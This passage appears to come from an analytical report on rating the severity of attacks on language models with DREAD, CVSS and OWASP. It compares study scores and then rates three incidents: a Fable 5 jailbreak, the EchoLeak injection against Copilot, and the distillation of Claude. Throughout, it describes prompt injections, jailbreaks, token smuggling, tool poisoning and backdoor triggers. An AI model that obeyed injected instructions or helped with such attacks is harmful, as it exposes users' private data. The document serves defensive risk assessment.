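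Many repeated answers remained in the data. Llama gave the DREAD ratings 8, 9, 8, 8 and 6 to eight different attacks, including five of the eight poisoning attacks, and 8, 9, 7, 8 and 6 to another eight. Mansour Bahar and Wazan noticed some of this repetition and suspected that the models were reusing memorized values, though they accepted Llama's explanation that three of the black-box jailbreaks were similar. Whatever the cause, sixteen of the 56 attacks received one of two nearly identical sets of ratings, so Llama's scores provide little information about their order.

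### What averaging and rounding do to the scores

Combining the three models' ratings introduced changes of its own. Universal prompt injection, a method for generating injections automatically, has a published DREAD score of 8.0. None of the models gave it that score. Each one's five ratings add up to 39, for a composite of 7.8:

| Factor | GPT-4o | Llama | Perplexity | Mean | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
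| Damage | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.33 | 8 |
| Reproducibility | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.67 | 9 |
| Exploitability | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.67 | 9 |
| Affected users | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.67 | 8 |
| Discoverability | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 6 |
| **Total** | **39** | **39** | **39** | **39** | **40** |

Four of the five means round up and one rounds down, which adds a point to the total. Universal prompt injection therefore ties with the personal-information attack for the highest score in the study, instead of coming 0.2 behind it. With three raters, rounding can move a factor's mean, and therefore a composite score, by at most a third of a point. The scores cover so little of the scale that a third of a point is most of the distance between the first and last classes.

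The published scores also contain plain mistakes. The three damage ratings for an injection hidden in images and sounds are 7, 8 and 9, but the published average is 7 instead of 8. Correcting this and removing the rounding raises the attack's score from 7.2 to 7.53, which moves it from a tie for fourth among the prompt injections to a tie for second. TF-Attack, an evasion attack, scores 7.4 in the main text and 7.8 in the appendix, but the researchers' stated method gives 7.6.

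The problem is worse for CVSS, where the answers are categories. Each of the three models gave the same answers for two prompt injections, *Ignore Previous Prompt* and *Formalized Prompt Injection*. For both, GPT-4o and Perplexity rated the harm to confidentiality "none" and Llama rated it "high". The published result is "none" for the first attack, which is the majority answer, and "low" for the second, which is between the two answers. The first attack therefore scores 7.5 and the second 8.2.

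Combining the answers one question at a time can also produce a set of answers that none of the models gave. The models' CVSS scores for universal prompt injection are 6.1, 10 and 7.5, with a mean of 7.9. The combined answers give 9.3, the only Critical score among the eight prompt injections. If Mansour Bahar and Wazan had averaged the final scores instead, *Ignore Previous Prompt* and *Formalized Prompt Injection* would tie for first at 8.3 and universal prompt injection would come third.

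Averaging the raters' composite scores without rounding the factors would avoid most of these errors. A stronger model wouldn't prevent any of them, because they happen after the rating.

### Eight prompt injections under three metrics

Changing the metric can also change the order. The next table compares the eight prompt injections under DREAD, CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating. The OWASP method averages eight likelihood ratings and seven impact ratings in groups, then multiplies the two results. Its scores here are recalculated from the published factor ratings and divided by ten, as in the study. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

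| Prompt injection | DREAD, published | DREAD, unrounded | CVSS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 8.0 | 7.80 | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Ignore Previous Prompt | 7.6 | 7.53 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Indirect, through a file | 7.4 | 7.40 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Images and sounds | 7.2 | 7.53 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Virtual (planted in training) | 7.2 | 7.33 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Formalized | 7.2 | 7.20 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| JudgeDeceiver | 6.2 | 6.40 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
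| Chat history tampering | 6.2 | 6.33 | 5.9 | 3.2 |

Universal prompt injection ranks first under DREAD and CVSS but third under OWASP, which ranks virtual prompt injection first. Indirect injection ranks third under DREAD and ties for last under CVSS. *Ignore Previous Prompt* ranks second under DREAD and sixth under OWASP.

Treating the three metrics as raters gives a W of about 0.63, using the published DREAD scores. The three language models reached 0.79 when they ranked the same attacks with DREAD, so for this class the choice of metric affects the order more than the choice of model. Most of the agreement between metrics comes from JudgeDeceiver and chat history tampering, which are near the bottom of every column. Without those two, W falls to 0.27, below the level expected by chance.

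Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Indirect injection differs from *Formalized Prompt Injection* in two of its CVSS answers, which rate the attack as complex and as needing a victim to do something, such as open a file. Those answers lower the score from 8.2 to 5.9. The study's version of DREAD has no factor for the victim's actions, so a rater can only account for them under exploitability or reproducibility. Virtual prompt injection scores well under OWASP partly because that method gives higher scores to attacks that are hard to detect, which DREAD doesn't measure.

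Both orders are reasonable because the metrics measure different things. Someone deciding how to warn users might care a lot about whether the victim has to open a file, while a company whose assistant opens hundreds of files a day without asking anyone might care less.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought that OWASP separated attacks a little better than CVSS because its scale is longer. But the models' scores differed far more with OWASP. For indirect injection, the OWASP scores calculated from their ratings are 1.5 for GPT-4o, 3.7 for Perplexity and 6.7 for Llama, while their DREAD scores are 7.8, 6.6 and 7.8. Much of the OWASP gap comes from harm to confidentiality, which GPT-4o rated 0 and the other two rated 8. That rating depends on which example the rater considers, since a hidden instruction to forward someone's email would harm confidentiality, but one that only makes the assistant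 give a silly answer wouldn't.

SSVC gives an action instead of a score, and it put 47 of the 56 attacks in its most urgent category. Seven of the eight prompt injections are in that category, so SSVC does not rank those seven against each other.

Severity scores for ordinary software vulnerabilities have the same problem. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems: SSVC, the Exploitability Index and EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. The study sorted the scores into bins and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa between CVSS and each of the others ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.03 to −0.59. A strongly negative alpha can occur when one system puts most flaws in its high bins and the other puts most in its low ones. A "High" from one system therefore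 can't stand in for a "High" from another, though the systems could still rank flaws in the same order while using different bins.

### Newer tests of language models as raters

GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 are now old models, so their scoring tendencies are weak evidence of how a current model would score attacks. Researchers have since tested language models as severity raters on a much larger scale, although they used CVSS scores for ordinary software flaws instead of DREAD scores for attacks on language models.

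In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Llama, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini score more than 31,000 recent vulnerabilities from their written descriptions. ChatGPT-5 had the highest precision, but results varied between models and between CVSS questions. A model with high overall accuracy can therefore still often get a particular question wrong. Jafarikhah and colleagues recommend better descriptions and more context, which people surveyed by Wunder and colleagues also asked for.

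Training a model for the task helps. *VLAI* (2025) describes a model based on RoBERTa, a small language model, that predicts a flaw's severity band from its description. The researchers tested it on new flaws before their official scores came out. The predictions matched the official bands about 85 percent of the time, and the misses were usually off by one band. This is a stronger test than the one with nine old vulnerabilities, because the model couldn't have memorized scores that didn't exist yet.

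A band that is right 85 percent of the time is good enough for a first sorting of new reports, but not for ranking them, since all the flaws within a band are tied. Wrong ratings tended to be slightly too high, which the researchers considered safer.

Small models without such training do much worse, and their answers often contradict each other. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model answer the CVSS questions and give a score and a severity label. The score matched the CVSS formula's result for those answers in only 3.4 percent of cases, and the label matched the score in 37 percent.

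| Source of the severity label | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label written by the untrained model | 20.8% |
| Label calculated from the untrained model's answers | 43.5% |
| Method based on word frequencies | 65.3% |
| Model trained for the task | 69.6% |

Calculating the label from the model's answers more than doubles its accuracy, but calculating the numerical score the same way raises the average error from 1.58 points, for scores the model wrote itself, to 2.08. A model may estimate a flaw's overall severity fairly well while getting several of the individual questions wrong. If the same is true of DREAD, a language model's composite score could look sensible even when its five ratings don't explain it.

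The method based on word frequencies doesn't model how an attack works, yet it comes within about four points of the trained language model. The vocabulary of the descriptions seems to contain much of what a model needs to match official labels. Vocabulary may not help with a new kind of attack whose description uses unfamiliar words, or with a jailbreak paper that describes every result as severe.

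The safest approach is for the rater to answer the questions and a program to do the arithmetic. Aviv and colleagues did this with their human raters, so any disagreement in their study came from the ratings. When a language model writes its own total, disagreement could also come from arithmetic errors.

Accuracy in all these tests means agreement with an official label, and official labels differ between organizations. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines how organizations differ in assigning CVSS scores. It cites earlier work in which language models learned the scoring habits of particular organizations with more than 70 percent accuracy. A company could use such a model to keep its ratings consistent. But two models trained on different organizations' habits would reproduce those organizations' disagreements, and each would look accurate when tested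 against its own organization's labels.

Sometimes a description lacks the information needed to score a vulnerability. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tests models on bug bounty reports, in which outside researchers describe flaws to a company in the hope of a reward. The CVSS ratings agreed when each report was reviewed serve as the correct answers. Reading one question differently can move the score by as much as 1.4 points and change the severity band. In one case the report didn't specify who calls the vulnerable function, so the attacker could be either on the network or on the machine. The official answer was one of these, and some models chose the other. Counting that as an error makes accuracy easier to measure, but a person with the same report could have made either choice.

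## Fifty attacks scored for education, compared with the first study

Zahid and colleagues published their DREAD scores for language models in education in August 2025. Their raters were people, who used a scale with written anchors and scored each attack for the tutoring, grading and administrative systems of a school or university. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had used language models as raters, with no anchors between 1 and 10 and no particular setting. Comparing the attacks that appear in both studies therefore tests whether the ranking holds when the raters, scale and setting all change.

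### Where the attacks and scores came from

The fifty attacks come from a systematic literature review. Searches of three databases returned 1,542 articles published from 2020 to 2024, and screening cut these to 60. Zahid and colleagues added ten more by hand, from sources such as the AI Incident Database. They sorted the results into 39 attacks on models and 11 on the infrastructure around them, such as servers and storage. They left out papers about using a language model to attack something else, so the list doesn't cover phishing emails written by a chatbot.

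Security and education experts on the team rated four attacks Critical, 32 High, 14 Medium and none Low. The Critical attacks, which all scored 9.0, are direct injection, adversarial prompts (another way of adding hostile instructions to a prompt), the multi-step jailbreak, and token smuggling, which splits up or encodes banned words so that a filter misses them. A student might use token smuggling to get exam questions out of a university's chatbot.

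The number of Critical attacks depends heavily on the severity bands, which the team took from the US standards agency NIST. With EC-Council's bands, the same ratings would make 21 of the fifty attacks Critical and the other 29 High.

The study gives one rating per factor for each attack. It doesn't report how many experts took part or what each of them chose, so readers can't calculate Kendall's W or any other measure of agreement. The experts may have agreed at once, or one may have persuaded the rest. Zahid and colleagues call the ratings subjective and say that they "would likely vary when assessed by other experts". They also expect a particular institution to get different scores.

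Before using DREAD, the team had also labeled each attack's complexity as low, medium or high, based on the skill and knowledge it requires. The DREAD bands follow those labels closely:

| Complexity | Attacks | Average DREAD score | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 8.3 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 15 | 7.9 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| High | 22 | 6.5 | 0 | 9 | 13 |

One could guess most of the Medium scores from the complexity label alone. This is unsurprising because three of the five factors are higher for easier attacks, but it means the DREAD ranking adds less to the complexity labels than its five columns suggest.

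Zahid and colleagues' ratings don't always match their descriptions of the attacks. In a fine-tuned backdoor, an attacker hides a trigger in a model and uploads it for others to download and adapt. They write that this takes in-depth knowledge and highly complex skills, but they give it a 10 for exploitability, the rating for attacks that need no skill or use available tools. A 5, the rating for attacks that need specialised skills, would lower the composite score from 7.0 to 6.0 and move the attack from High to Medium.

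### Who is attacking?

A score also depends on the attacker the rater imagines. Zahid and colleagues give ransomware 7.0, joint 28th of the fifty attacks, assuming that the attackers carry it out by themselves. They miscalculated the score for a criminal who rents it ready-made, which they put at 9.5, but they are right that renting matters. Ransomware would score 8.0 and rank joint 15th if renting raised only reproducibility, and would score 9.0 and rank joint first if it also raised exploitability. Reaching 9.5 would require a higher rating for discoverability as well. The damage and the number of victims are the same in every case, so two raters who agree completely about what ransomware does could still rank it very differently if one imagines an expert working alone and the other a criminal who rents it.

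CVSS has the same problem, although it accounts for the attacker more directly. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores a threat called token wasting twice, and the second score is higher because the attacker no longer needs high privileges on the system. Privileges can make a large difference under CVSS 3.1, where an otherwise easy network attack that only makes a service unavailable scores 4.9 if it needs high privileges and 7.5 if it needs none.

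White-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights, raise this question for every rater. In the study by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, the white-box jailbreak GCG got an 8 for exploitability, which is reasonable if the attacker has downloaded an open model. Otherwise, as Nagaraja and Bahsi point out, the attacker may first have to break into part of the system to learn the model's parameters.

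Nagaraja and Bahsi separate what an attacker must already have achieved from the attack itself. For example, to leak patient records through a prompt injection, the attacker first has to control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic. They argue that the CVSS scores in the 56-attack study varied so little partly because the raters scored each attack in isolation, and that scoring whole attack paths would distinguish the attacks better. Scoring paths is an improvement because it makes clear what kind of attacker the analyst assumed, but two analysts can still draw different paths to the same goal and disagree.

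### Which attacks match

Similar names don't reliably show that two studies scored the same attack. GCG, for example, looks like a match for the education study's "token-level jailbreak". In the 56-attack study, GCG scores 7.8 and Do Anything Now, a jailbreak that asks the model to play an unrestricted character, scores 7.2. In the education study, the token-level jailbreak scores 5.5 and Do Anything Now scores 8.0. Treating GCG and the token-level jailbreak as the same attack would therefore show a large reversal in the rankings.

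But Zahid and colleagues define a token-level jailbreak as one that exploits special or anomalous tokens, which a model processes in unusual ways. GCG finds its string of characters by automated search and doesn't need special tokens. The closest attack in the education study is probably the "vocabulary attack", which searches a model's vocabulary for words that trigger the behavior an attacker wants. It scores 6.5, still well below Do Anything Now. The experts probably would have ranked GCG lower as well, because they marked down almost everything that requires detailed knowledge of a model. Since they didn't score GCG, the comparison below leaves it out.

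Seven attacks are similar enough in the two studies to compare. Both studies cite the same research paper for each of five attacks, while the other two match only by description. The ratings are in DREAD order.

| Attack | Basis for the match | Language models' ratings | Score | Experts' ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data leakage | Same paper | 9, 8, 8, 9, 6 | 8.0 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 10, 10 | 8.5 |
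| Direct injection | Description | 8, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 7.6 | 5, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9.0 |
| Training-data extraction | Same paper | 9, 8, 8, 8, 5 | 7.6 | 7.5, 10, 10, 7.5, 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Indirect injection | Same paper | 8, 8, 8, 7, 6 | 7.4 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 10, 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Embedding attack | Same paper | 8, 9, 7, 7, 6 | 7.4 | 5, 7.5, 5, 7.5, 5 | 6.0 |
| Do Anything Now | Description | 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.2 | 5, 7.5, 7.5, 10, 10 | 8.0 |
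| Composite backdoor | Same paper | 8, 8, 7, 7, 5 | 7.0 | 7.5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.5 |

An embedding attack changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of the words themselves. A composite backdoor is a hidden trigger that works only when several key phrases appear in different parts of the prompt. Model theft isn't in the table because the 56-attack study doesn't include it.

### Fifteen agreements and two reversals

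Seven attacks make 21 pairs. In the next table, "same" means both studies ranked the same attack in a pair higher, and "tied" means at least one study gave the two attacks equal scores.

| | Direct injection | Training-data extraction | Indirect injection | Embedding attack | Do Anything Now | Composite backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personal-data leakage** | reversed | tied | same | same | same | same |
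| **Direct injection** | | tied | same | same | same | same |
| **Training-data extraction** | | | same | same | same | same |
| **Indirect injection** | | | | tied | tied | same |
| **Embedding attack** | | | | | reversed | same |
| **Do Anything Now** | | | | | | same |

Fifteen pairs of attacks are in the same order in both studies, two are reversed and four are tied. Kendall's W, adjusted for ties, is about 0.92, compared with an average of 0.5 for two random rankings. Among the five attacks that trace to the same papers, eight pairs are in the same order, two are tied and none are reversed.

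This is much better than the earlier evidence would suggest. The three language models' rankings of whole classes of attack matched no better than chance. Averaging their ratings may have canceled out some of each model's quirks, and individual attacks also differ more than class averages do.

The scores are less alike, differing by about one point on average. The experts' scores range from 5.5 to 9.0, and the models' only from 7.0 to 8.0. Because the models' range is so narrow, five of the fifteen agreements depend on a gap of 0.2, which is one point on one factor. One of the five is direct injection's lead over indirect injection. Both studies put direct injection first, but if the models had rated it one point lower on one factor, the two would have tied.

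Including just one more possible match would lower the agreement between the studies. Both seem to draw on a 2023 paper by Haoran Li and colleagues about multi-step jailbreaks that extract personal information. Mansour Bahar and Wazan treat it as a privacy attack and score it 7.0. Zahid and colleagues score multi-step jailbreaks in general, in which a series of prompts gradually weakens a model's safeguards, at 9.0. Including this attack would add five reversals, two ties and no agreements, and lower W to about 0.68. The definitions differ enough to justify leaving it out, but someone who matched attacks by source alone would have included it.

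### Why the two studies differ

The two studies used different raters, anchors, settings and names for the attacks, so the cause of any one difference between their scores is uncertain. The factor ratings suggest some possible causes.

Personal-data leakage and direct injection swap order in the overall ranking between the two studies, but they don't swap order on any single factor. In both studies, leakage scored higher on damage and injection scored higher on reproducibility. The language models scored leakage higher by one point on damage and two on affected users, and injection higher by one on reproducibility. The experts gave both attacks a 10 for affected users, which removes part of leakage's lead, and scored injection 2.5 points higher on both reproducibility and exploitability. The reversal therefore comes from the sizes of the gaps, which depend a great deal on the scale.

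Anchors probably explain much of the difference in discoverability. The language models, which had no anchors, rated all seven attacks 5 or 6. The experts' ratings ranged from 5, for attacks that require in-depth knowledge of the model, to 10, for attacks that someone can find with simple prompts or trial and error. In the education study, Do Anything Now scores two points higher than the embedding attack, and one of those points comes from discoverability. In the 56-attack study, the embedding attack scores 0.2 higher because it was rated one point higher on reproducibility.

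The setting may matter most for affected users, the factor on which the studies disagree most often. The language models scored training-data extraction as affecting more people than either kind of injection or Do Anything Now, while the experts scored it as affecting fewer. The experts were counting students, staff and managers at an institution, but the people whose details are in a model's training data may have no connection with the university. Two raters can therefore give different scores and both be right if one counts everyone on the internet and the other counts everyone on campus.

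The effect of the raters is harder to isolate. The language models gave all seven attacks an 8 or 9 for damage, and the experts gave them a 5 or 7.5. Language models may tend to rate published attacks as severe, or their scores may be high only because they had no anchors. Giving the same three models the education study's anchors would help settle this. If their damage ratings then fell to match the experts', the lack of anchors would be the more likely cause.

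The number of agreements depends partly on how each study defines its entries. The education study, by Zahid and colleagues, mostly scores families of attacks, while the 56-attack study, by Mansour Bahar and Wazan, scores attacks from particular papers. The education study has one entry for obfuscation, which covers swapping words, adding characters and rearranging sentences, and scores it at 8.5, above Do Anything Now. The eight evasion attacks in the 56-attack study use much the same tricks. Three of them rank above Do Anything Now, one ties with it and four rank below. Whether obfuscation counts as an agreement or a reversal therefore depends on which of the eight is used for the comparison.

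The same is true of indirect injection. The indirect attack matched in the table scores 7.4, below direct injection at 7.6. Universal prompt injection is also an indirect attack but scores 8.0, so using it for the comparison would reverse the order.

Where the two sets of raters agreed, they may have recognized real differences in severity, or they may have picked up the same impression from the same papers, whose authors have some reason to present their attacks as easy and harmful. Neither study compared its scores with harm that any of the attacks had caused.

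### A third set of scores, for AI agents

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also publish a full set of factor ratings in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. The study covers 57 threats to the assistant, the model, and the servers, data stores and login systems they connect to. It uses the same anchors and bands as EC-Council and adds the five ratings for a score out of 50.

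Prompt injection scores the maximum of 50. Tool poisoning, an indirect injection hidden in a tool description that the assistant reads, scores 46.5. Huang and colleagues gave that score as one reason for focusing their experiments on tool poisoning.

Eight threats are Critical, 33 High, 13 Medium and three Low. The ratings for SQL injection add up to 32.5, not the printed 30. An insecure connection to a server scores 39.5, which falls between the top of the High band (39) and the bottom of the Critical band (40). The researchers call it Critical.

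As in the education study, there are no individual ratings. Huang and colleagues based many of their scores on the severity scores in an existing list of the top 25 MCP vulnerabilities, so if that list overrates a threat, their ranking may too.

The anchors cause visible trouble with leaks of confidential data, for which EC-Council's damage scale has no suitable rating. The study has three threats of this kind, with three different damage ratings:

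- Data leakage that breaks regulations gets a 10, the anchor for destroying a system or its data.
- Disclosure of sensitive information by the model gets a 9, the anchor for *non-sensitive* administrative data.
- Extraction of confidential data without permission gets a 5, the anchor for information disclosure.

The descriptions don't explain a five-point range. A team rating the theft of confidential data could use this table to justify almost any score from the middle of the scale to the top.

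Several of the MCP threats also appear in the education study. Dividing the MCP scores by five puts them on the education study's ten-point range, though the two studies still define the points on their scales differently.

| Threat | MCP study | Education study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10.0 | 9.0 direct, 8.0 indirect |
| Remote code execution | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Denial of service against the model | 7.6 | 8.5 |
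| Model theft | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| Supply-chain attack | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Training-data poisoning | 5.0 | 7.0 to 8.0 |

The education study scores three kinds of poisoning, so poisoning has no single counterpart there. The other six threats make 15 pairs. The MCP study's entry for prompt injection doesn't separate direct from indirect injection, so either can reasonably be matched to it. With direct injection, the two studies rank ten pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, and two are ties. With indirect injection, they rank seven in the same order and five in the opposite order, and three are ties.

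Some of the differences make sense given what each system can do. Huang and colleagues give prompt injection a 10 for damage, and Zahid and colleagues give direct injection a 5. A hijacked assistant with access to tools can delete files or send data to a stranger, whereas a hijacked tutoring chatbot may only give a student a bad answer, so an average of the two ratings would describe neither system.

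The setting doesn't explain the ratings for model theft and training-data poisoning as easily. In the MCP study, theft gets a 9 for exploitability and poisoning gets a 2.5, the score for attacks that need advanced programming and networking skills. The education study reverses the order, giving theft a 5 and poisoning a 10. Zahid and colleagues reason that a thief has to design prompts, collect the answers and train a copy, while planting bad data in a public source takes little skill. Huang and colleagues rate theft as something an attacker can do with a web proxy, a common tool for intercepting and changing web traffic, but they don't explain how.

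This is a disagreement about facts, so resolving it would require finding out what each attack takes in practice, not changing the weights or rewording the anchors. Until then, a team that followed the MCP scores would protect its model before its training data, while one that followed the education scores would probably do the reverse.

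## Scoring a jailbreak, a prompt injection and a model theft side by side

Most published tables score types of attack, so the rater has to imagine the attacker, the target and the outcome. Real incidents supply some of those details. Three recent ones are a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the EchoLeak prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the copying of Claude by three Chinese AI companies. A careful rater could still score each of them several points higher or lower.

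### The three cases

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, Amazon researchers found prompts that got around its safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions on June 30.

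CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the jailbreak "remains contested". When Anthropic repeated the tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

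EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies let read their employees' email and documents. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single crafted email could make Copilot send data to an outsider with no account on the system. The attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defenses, but the recipient didn't have to click anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.

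The model theft became public in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. Nobody took Claude's weights, and the companies mostly targeted particular abilities, such as coding and using tools. Anthropic was both the target and the investigator, and it uses the case to argue for export controls that it already supported.

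### Two readings of every factor

Each DREAD factor has a narrow and a broad reading, and a rater could defend either.

| Factor | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Harm the attack adds at once | Plausible later harm as well |
| Reproducibility | A single attempt | An attacker who can keep trying |
| Exploitability | Skill needed to devise the attack | Skill needed to repeat it |
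| Affected users | People the attack reaches directly | Everyone it could eventually harm |
| Discoverability | Before anyone reported it | After public reports |

The next table shows ratings under both readings, on the education study's scale of 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5. Reproducibility here means how reliably an attack works, as it did for Howard and LeBlanc, not how many steps it takes. Each cell gives the narrow rating first.

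| Factor | Fable 5 jailbreak | EchoLeak | Copying of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 0 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 10 | 5 / 10 |
| Reproducibility | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 10 |
| Exploitability | 5 / 7.5 | 5 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Affected users | 0 / 10 | 2.5 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| Discoverability | 5 / 7.5 | 5 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| **Composite score** | **3.0 / 8.5** | **5.0 / 10.0** | **5.0 / 9.0** |

The jailbreak scores 0 for damage if weaker models offered the same help, and 7.5 if someone uses the exploit code to steal personal data. Repeating the jailbreak would take less skill than devising it, but using the code would still take some skill. Its discoverability score rises only to 7.5 because Anthropic described what the prompts unlocked but didn't publish the prompts.

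EchoLeak gets at least a 7.5 for damage because work email almost always contains personal information. It gets a 10 if the stolen documents would let an attacker disrupt the company. Devising the attack took specialists, but sending a copy of the email would take almost no skill.

The copying of Claude scores 5 for exploitability under both readings because someone who knows how distillation works still needs the chips, the staff and the thousands of accounts. Discoverability is 10 under both because the technique was already public. The education study's damage scale has no anchor for a lost competitive advantage, so the damage score of 5 is a guess from the middle of the scale.

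The reproducibility ratings are provisional. A single prompt, email or account can fail, and retrying improves the attacker's chances in all three cases, so this doesn't distinguish them.

### Which pairs keep their order

If different people score the three cases, any of them can come first. For example, the jailbreak's broad score of 8.5 is well above the other two's narrow score of 5.0. The same applies when comparing scores from separate studies.

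A single rater can at least interpret each factor the same way for all three attacks. If each of the five factors has two possible interpretations, there are 32 combinations.

| Pair | First ranks higher | Tied | Second ranks higher | First's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak and jailbreak | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Copying and jailbreak | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| EchoLeak and copying | 20 | 6 | 6 | −1.0 to 2.0 |

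The jailbreak always comes last, even though more than half of its score range overlaps with each of the other two ranges. Changing its broad damage rating from 7.5 to 10 would produce some ties but no reversals. EchoLeak dominates the jailbreak under every combination, so no positive weights can reverse their order. The copying of Claude doesn't dominate the jailbreak, so the jailbreak can rank above it under some readings if exploitability has more than twice the weight of the other factors.

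Copying the model by distillation ranks above EchoLeak only if the rater scores discoverability as it was before disclosure and exploitability by the skill needed to devise the attack. Distillation then scores higher because anyone in the field already knew about it, while finding EchoLeak took specialists.

The jailbreak ranks last because it unlocked so little. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model at the time. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, could have given an attacker much of that skill. Its damage rating would be 10 under both readings. With the other ratings unchanged, its composite would run from 5.0 to 9.0, the same as for the copying, and none of the three pairs would keep its order. Anthropic knew of no universal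 jailbreak of Fable 5 when it restored access. In the education study, the multi-step jailbreak scores 9.0 and model theft scores 7.0, so jailbreaks can belong at either end of a ranking.

### What a jailbreak adds

A jailbreak's damage depends on what help the attacker could get elsewhere, which changes over time. In a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021 that every security scanner now detects. Jailbreaking a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model would behave the same way.

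This is a sensible way to measure one jailbreak, but it can mislead when every developer uses it. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous help after a jailbreak, each company can point to the other four and say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, although an attacker would be worse off if all five fixed theirs. The 0 for the Fable 5 jailbreak is therefore reasonable for deciding how urgently Anthropic should have acted, but less reasonable for judging how much danger the public is in.

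Damage also depends on how much of an attack the model can help with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. In its tests, the two strongest GPT-5.6 models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but couldn't carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target without human help. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3 percent. A jailbreak that helps with one step raises that chance much less than one that helps with all five.

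The developer can change what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says all users can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, says the same of that model. If the Amazon researchers were working with source code, most of what their prompts unlocked in June is now an ordinary feature. The exploit demonstration is an exception, because Anthropic's safeguards are still meant to block exploit development.

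### What an injection can reach

The damage from a prompt injection depends mostly on the application around the model. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, identifies three conditions that together make data theft possible: the system can read private data, takes in content that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. He had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

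Copilot met all three conditions. If the same injection hit an assistant that could read only public web pages, the attacker could distort its answers but would have no private data to steal. The damage rating would be 5, the education study's anchor for misleading output. An assistant that could also delete files or make payments might deserve a 10 even under the narrow reading.

Two companies using the same version of Copilot could therefore give EchoLeak different damage ratings and both be right. Microsoft has to choose one rating for all its customers, and the worst case is a reasonable choice. A customer can lower its risk by limiting what Copilot can read, even if the model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

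### Harm that comes later

Copying a model harms its developer immediately, because a competitor gets abilities that cost a lot to develop. Other people are harmed only if someone later misuses the copy. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that governments could use them for cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. This is plausible, but the broad damage rating of 10 is a forecast, because Anthropic gives no example of a distilled model causing such harm and doesn't measure how much the three companies' models improved.

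MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. A rater who treated the three campaigns as separate threats might give DeepSeek's a much lower damage rating, although even a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable for training.

Banning the accounts can stop further copying, but Anthropic can't get the answers back. DREAD has no factor for whether harm is permanent, so a rater can account for this only by raising the damage score. Prompt injection can also do permanent harm. If someone had used EchoLeak to steal medical records, Microsoft's fix wouldn't have made them private again.

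### Who counts as an affected user

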